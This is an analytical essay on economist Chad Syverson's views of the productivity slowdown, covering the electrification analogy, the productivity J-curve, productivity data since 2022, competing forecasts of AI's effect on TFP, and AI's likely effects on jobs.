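Gordon and Syverson agree that the slowdown was real but disagree about whether it will last. Gordon argues that the great inventions of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and running water, changed nearly every part of life, and that many of their gains, such as those from replacing horses with motor vehicles, could come only once. In his view, computers changed much less. As Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) summarize his position, the information technology revolution raised productivity growth for only about a decade and has mostly run its course. If so, the slow growth of 1974–1994 was the normal pace, and the boom that followed was an interruption.

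This led Gordon to forecast growth of 1.55 percent a year, the lowest of the forecasts that Sichel compared in a presentation. The highest was 2.1 percent, and Sichel expected about 1.8 percent. He pointed out that quality-adjusted semiconductor prices were still falling by about 30 percent a year, although the official producer index showed almost no decline. This rapid decline is a reason to doubt that progress in computing had ended, but better chips raise productivity in other industries only if those industries find good uses for them.

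Gordon has since found more support for pessimism in manufacturing. He and Ryu attribute the sector's weak productivity growth partly to import competition, which cut profits and investment, and partly to diminishing returns to innovation. They also find that robots have had little effect.

### The comparison with electrification

The Spring 2013 issue of the *International Productivity Monitor* contained an article by Gordon on the return of slow growth and a short comment by Syverson on Byrne and colleagues' paper. In that comment, *Will History Repeat Itself?* (Syverson 2013), he showed that productivity in the computer era had followed much the same path as during electrification. In a later essay for Chicago Booth, he gave the dates and approximate growth rates, and called the earlier period the "portable power" era because it included the internal combustion engine as well as the electric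 motor.

| Phase | Portable power | Information technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow growth | 1890–1915, under 1.5% a year | About 1970–1995, about 1.5% |
| Acceleration | 1915 to mid-1920s, about 3% | 1995–2004, about 3% |
| Second slowdown | Mid-1920s to mid-1930s | From 2005, about 1.2% |
| Second acceleration | After the mid-1930s, toward 3% | Not yet visible in 2017 |

To explain the delays, Syverson draws on Paul David's history of factories that first replaced the steam engine with one electric motor and only later gave each machine its own. The small motors replaced the long shafts and belts that had carried power from the central engine, so owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others. But owners first had to think of this, and even then it often made sense to wait until the old building wore out. Much of the effort went into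 intangible capital that the statistics do not count, an idea that Syverson later developed with Brynjolfsson and Rock as the productivity J-curve.

Syverson told Steelman that a first wave of gains comes from swapping the old technology for the new one, and a second comes when people find entirely different ways of working. This explains well why gains arrive late. It explains the second acceleration less convincingly, because David dated the main gains from redesigned factories to the 1920s, close to the first acceleration. The second, after the mid-1930s, also overlapped with recovery from the Depression and then with the Second World War. Productivity figures for the whole economy cannot be used to separate the effects of electricity from those of the recovery and the war.

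The comparison also rests on only two eras, and the outcome of one was still unknown when Syverson wrote. He chose where each era began after seeing the data, which makes a close match easier to find. Electrification does show that productivity growth can recover after a technology's first boom has ended, so the slowdown after 2004 was not enough to prove Gordon right. It doesn't show how likely a recovery was or when one would come, and Syverson wrote that a second wave was possible but not certain. The faster growth since 2022 would support his view only if information technology, including AI, caused it.

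## What he expects of AI, and how far the data bear him out

Syverson began writing about AI in 2017. Image-recognition software had recently matched human accuracy on a standard test, and technology executives were predicting a boom, but productivity growth had been slow for more than a decade. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2017) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* that these facts were compatible, because a technology can show great promise for years before it visibly affects national output.

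In a lightly revised version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) considered four explanations:

- **False hopes.** AI might disappoint, as nuclear power did when it failed to make electricity almost free.
- **Mismeasurement.** Syverson had already rejected this as the main cause of the slowdown.
- **Concentrated gains.** A few firms might be capturing the benefits and wasting much of them in fighting over them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeting advertisements and trading securities, where one firm's gain is often another's loss.
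- **Delay.** Firms might not yet have installed enough AI, or made the other changes needed to use it well.

They favored delay as the explanation, partly because slow growth in one decade does little to predict growth in the next. In American data since 1948, labor productivity growth over ten years explained less than 1 percent of the variation in growth over the next ten. But that period contains only six or seven separate decades, so the test could easily miss a moderate link.

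Their other evidence came from earlier technologies. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, more than 25 years after the integrated circuit was invented. Firms that invested in information technology saw the largest gains about seven years later. Online shopping made up 0.2 percent of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10 percent almost two decades later.

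This history makes a delay plausible, but productivity figures in 2017 would have been just as weak if the hopes for AI were false. A delay in AI also could not have caused a slowdown that began in the mid-2000s. Syverson told Steelman in 2018 that the country's stock of AI capital was "essentially zero." The paper gave good reasons not to treat slow growth as evidence against AI's future benefits, but it did not explain the slowdown.

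### Drivers and call centers

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used two examples to show that fairly ordinary uses of AI could raise national productivity. About 3.5 million Americans drove vehicles for a living in 2016. Suppose self-driving vehicles allowed 1.5 million people to do the same work. Private employers had 122 million workers, so they would need only 120 million to produce the same output, and labor productivity would rise to

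122 / 120 = 1.017

times its old level. That is a gain of 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percentage points a year over a decade. Call centers employed about 2.2 million people. If AI replaced 60 percent of them, the same calculation gives a gain of about 1 percent, or 0.1 points a year.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if displaced workers either leave employment or find jobs where they produce as much as the average worker. If the two million drivers moved to jobs with half the average output, the gain would be about 0.8 percent instead of 1.7 percent. The calculation also leaves out the people who would build, maintain and monitor the vehicles, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that the new industry might at first employ more people than it displaced. They left out some possible gains too, such as making better use of cars that sit parked 95 percent of the time.

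The ten-year period was also an assumption. They cited a much more cautious projection by the researcher Levy, who expected self-driving technology to reduce the number of long-distance trucking jobs in 2024 by about 55,000.

Syverson told Steelman that "six to eight more applications" of this size would end the slowdown. Productivity growth had fallen by 1.5 points, and the two examples would restore about 0.27 of that. Making up the rest would take about seven more applications as large as driving, or nine of the two examples' average size, so his estimate is slightly optimistic even if every assumption holds.

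### The productivity J-curve

The 2017 paper also sketched the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson developed into a full model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts AI has to train its staff, reorganize their work and prepare its data. These efforts create intangible capital, but the statistics count only their cost. When the company later uses this capital to make goods, the statistics count the goods but not the capital.

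Consider a company that begins with 100 units of output and 100 units of input:

| Stage | Sales | Uncounted intangibles built | Counted inputs | Uncounted inputs | Measured productivity | True productivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Building | 95 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Harvest | 121 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 1.21 | 1.10 |

While the company is building, some employees switch from making goods to redesigning how the company works. Sales fall to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent, although true output is 105. In the harvest stage, measured productivity rises by 27 percent and true productivity by less than 5 percent.

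For a whole economy, the error depends on how fast firms are increasing their uncounted investment. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides for an Australian workshop, gives a simple formula that assumes intangible and ordinary capital grow at the same rate:

true TFP growth = (1 − s) × measured TFP growth + s × (i − k)

Here s is uncounted investment as a share of all output, i is the growth rate of that investment, and k is the growth rate of capital. Suppose s is 10 percent, measured TFP growth is 1 percent, and capital grows by 3 percent a year. If uncounted investment grows by 8 percent, true TFP growth is 1.4 percent, so the statistics understate it. If that investment later grows by only 1 percent, true growth is 0.7 percent and the statistics overstate it.

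Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the uncounted capital by comparing companies' stock market values with the assets on their books. A dollar of research and development (R&D) capital was associated with about two dollars of market value, which suggests about one dollar of uncounted capital. R&D had little effect on measured productivity growth, though, because firms had invested in it at a steady rate for decades.

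The effect of computers was larger. By 2016, the true level of TFP was 3.7 percent higher than the official one because of uncounted capital connected with hardware, an error that had built up over almost 50 years. For software the difference was 12.4 percent. Official figures had already begun to overstate productivity growth because of hardware, but it was less clear whether the same was true of software. In the published paper, the combined difference is 15.9 percent by the end of 2017.

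These estimates for computers are rough. The researchers had no data on individual firms' computer capital, so they assumed that each dollar of it was associated with $10 of market value. They based this on an earlier estimate of about $12, with a standard error of $4. High share prices can also reflect market power or investors' optimism, and this method would count the resulting market value as intangible capital. In an earlier draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated the total difference at 22 percent.

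Syverson says the J-curve did not cause the productivity slowdown. According to his 2022 slides, correcting for it makes the slowdown larger, at least through 2018. In the 2018 draft, measured TFP growth fell by 1.23 points, from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. Corrected growth fell by 1.68 points, from 2.53 to 0.85 percent, because the statistics missed more growth during the boom than after it.

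AI could have its own J-curve. Syverson estimated in his slides that if every dollar Australia spent on AI in 2022 was accompanied by five dollars of uncounted investment, the country's true output would be 0.4 percent higher than the official figure. He told the McKinsey Global Institute in 2024 that such understatement could last for 10 to 20 years. The statistics might still capture part of the gain, showing about 0.8 percentage points of extra annual growth when AI had really added 1.5.

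### Productivity since 2022

Measured productivity growth has risen. In a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American policy research organization, Syverson put growth in output per hour at about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. He excluded the sharp rise and fall during the pandemic, which he attributes mostly to temporary changes in the mix of businesses operating and how intensively they operated. If the faster growth lasted ten years, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than it otherwise would. Productivity is still growing much more slowly than it did in the 1995–2004 boom.

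Syverson doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, which began when AI investment was still very small relative to the economy. It also began a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Meanwhile, Americans had begun to change jobs and start businesses more often. In his interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, he said a third more businesses were being formed each month than in 2019, after decades of decline in business formation.

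AI may nonetheless be contributing to the acceleration now. By 2025 investment in AI was large enough to be obvious in national statistics, and more businesses were using it. Syverson argues that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. But a lasting rise in new businesses could also produce lasting growth, so the length of the acceleration is not enough to identify the cause.

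Comparing sectors is more informative, because if AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have sped up most in the sectors that use it most. Syverson calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying its productivity growth by its share of hours worked. He then compared the change in that contribution between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of the sector's firms using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, giving more weight to larger employers. Information, finance and professional services used AI most, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants used it least.

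Sectors that used more AI tended to accelerate more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail accelerated a lot despite using little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson calls leaving it out living "dangerously," and he is right to be wary. The only reason he gives for excluding retail is that it does not fit, and with so few sectors, removing one can change the result a great deal.

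Half of the 2019–25 period had passed before ChatGPT appeared, so some of the acceleration in high-adoption sectors may have come before they used much generative AI. These sectors also differ from mining or restaurants in many ways that could affect productivity, such as how easily employees can work from home.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a firmer conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, using evidence they mostly analyzed in June 2026. They judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far, and that the recent pickup in growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. Like Syverson, they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

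### Forecasts of AI's effect

Economists who forecast those effects disagree by a factor of ten or more. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two influential forecasts from 2024, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the same four quantities to estimate how much AI will raise TFP over ten years:

| Assumption or result | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
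| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI can do and how many of those tasks firms will find it profitable to automate. Anton Korinek and colleagues used a similar formula in a 2026 paper on the website of the AI company Anthropic. They calculated annual gains through 2030 of 0.12 points in a modest scenario, 0.51 in a substantial one and 2.10 in an extreme one.

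The acceleration Syverson describes is 0.7 points, almost exactly Aghion and Bunel's forecast. The match only weakly supports their forecast, because much of the acceleration came too early for AI to have caused it. If Acemoglu is right, AI would account for only about a tenth of an acceleration that size. The comparison is approximate, since the forecasts are for TFP and Syverson's figures are for labor productivity.

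The driving and call-center examples come to 0.27 points a year, about four times Acemoglu's forecast for all uses of AI. The total is higher partly because it includes the labor saved without subtracting the cost of the vehicles and software that replace it, whereas Acemoglu's formula uses the net cost saving on each task.

Syverson has a different reason for expecting more than Acemoglu does. He told the McKinsey Global Institute that the largest gains from a general purpose technology usually come from combining it with other changes, and that the sectors AI will affect most may not yet be known. The four-part formula measures savings on existing tasks and has no separate term for new products or reorganized companies, so it could miss much of what Syverson expects. But he does not estimate the size of those gains, which makes his optimism much harder to check than either forecast.

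### Testing the J-curve

Another difficulty is that a believer in AI could use the J-curve to explain any productivity figure. Syverson writes that weak measured productivity, even after AI has spread widely, would not show that AI is having no effect, because its benefits might be going unmeasured. A believer could then treat weak growth as a sign of hidden investment and strong growth as a sign of success.

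But the theory limits how much growth can be hidden. If AI were adding one percentage point to growth every year and none of it appeared in the statistics, uncounted investment would have to rise by about 1 percent of output each year. After five years firms would be spending about 5 percent of output on it, or $1.5 trillion a year in a $30 trillion economy. Researchers could look for spending on that scale by surveying firms about training, consultants and the hours employees spend redesigning their work.

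In their 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed that a new technology counts as general purpose at a given time only if investment in it creates substantial intangible capital. AI could fail this test. But they would measure the intangible capital through share prices, and a high price for a company that uses AI may show only that investors expect AI to succeed.

A more convincing test would be to follow individual firms for years, recording what they spend on AI, training and reorganization, and then what they produce. If heavy investors were no more productive than similar firms after seven to ten years, hidden investment would no longer be a good explanation for the lack of gains. Researchers would have to choose the comparison firms carefully, because well-managed firms may adopt AI earlier and would probably have outperformed others even without it. Syverson's earlier research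 similarly followed plants through census records, though those records would need far more detail on intangible spending.

### Jobs

In his 2024 interview with the McKinsey Global Institute, Syverson said he was "not really a doomer" about either apocalyptic stories or mass job losses. This was a passing remark rather than a worked-out view on AI safety. His reason, that people had always found new work after earlier general purpose technologies, applies only to jobs.

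He gave a fuller argument about jobs in the 2026 essay. If productivity doubled and output stayed the same, employers would need half as many hours of work. But higher productivity lowers costs and prices, so people buy more. New products create further demand for labor. Some workers will be more useful alongside AI, though others will compete with it. If AI raises productivity much faster in some industries than in others, the slower industries can hire people who lose their jobs.

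He told Steelman that farming, his main precedent, employed more than 60 percent of American workers in the mid-nineteenth century and about 2 percent by 2018. He also said that if a machine could make everything people now consume, the problem would be how to share its output, since giving it all to its owner would be a bad outcome.

So far the employment data fit his expectation of adjustment, though they cover only a few years. The early studies Syverson cites found very little effect on employment in either direction. Carollo and colleagues also describe the overall effects as small, but report some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

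His optimism depends on how fast AI raises productivity. Earlier general purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, and the economy absorbed this easily. Some of AI's promoters predict an extra 5 to 10 points a year, which Syverson says might be more than the economy could absorb even if it lasted only a few years. With an extra 10 points a year, output per hour would be a third higher after three years, and people would have to buy a third more goods and services to keep total hours of work unchanged. With an extra 1.5 points, they would have to buy less than 5 percent more. The move out of farming took more than a century, so it offers little guidance about whether workers could change jobs within a few years.
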